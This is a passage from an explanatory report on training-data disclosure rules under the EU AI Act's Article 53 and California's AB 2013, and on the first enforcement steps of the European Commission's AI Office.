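Article 53 of the AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, including openly released ones, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers the main datasets, the types of data and the most important websites from which the provider collected material. For most companies, those websites are the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

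California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems available to the public in the state and released or substantially modified since 2022. Their developers must post a high-level summary of the training data online. The summary must describe the sources, the types of labels, any cleaning and its purpose, and when the data was collected. It must also disclose whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law exempts some systems, including those used only for security or for flying aircraft. It sets no penalty, so enforcement would have to rely on other laws, such as California's rules on unfair competition.

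These summaries can help outsiders find out where a model's data came from, and California's questions about labels and cleaning are particularly useful. But neither law requires developers to publish what share of labels are wrong or how many records cleaning removed from each group, so a developer could answer every question and still have a badly mislabelled dataset.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews described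 incidents at AI laboratories, rather than faults in training data, as the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

The Commission unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so the Commission may depend heavily on outsiders to point out where to look. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report, describes new channels through which the public, companies that build on general-purpose models, and whistleblowers can report suspected violations. The whistleblower channel could matter most for data quality, because a data scientist may know about a fault that does not appear in any published summary.

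National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and many were slow to prepare. Member states were supposed to name a single point of contact by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026. Authorities cannot penalise companies for breaching Article 10 until December 2027 at the earliest.
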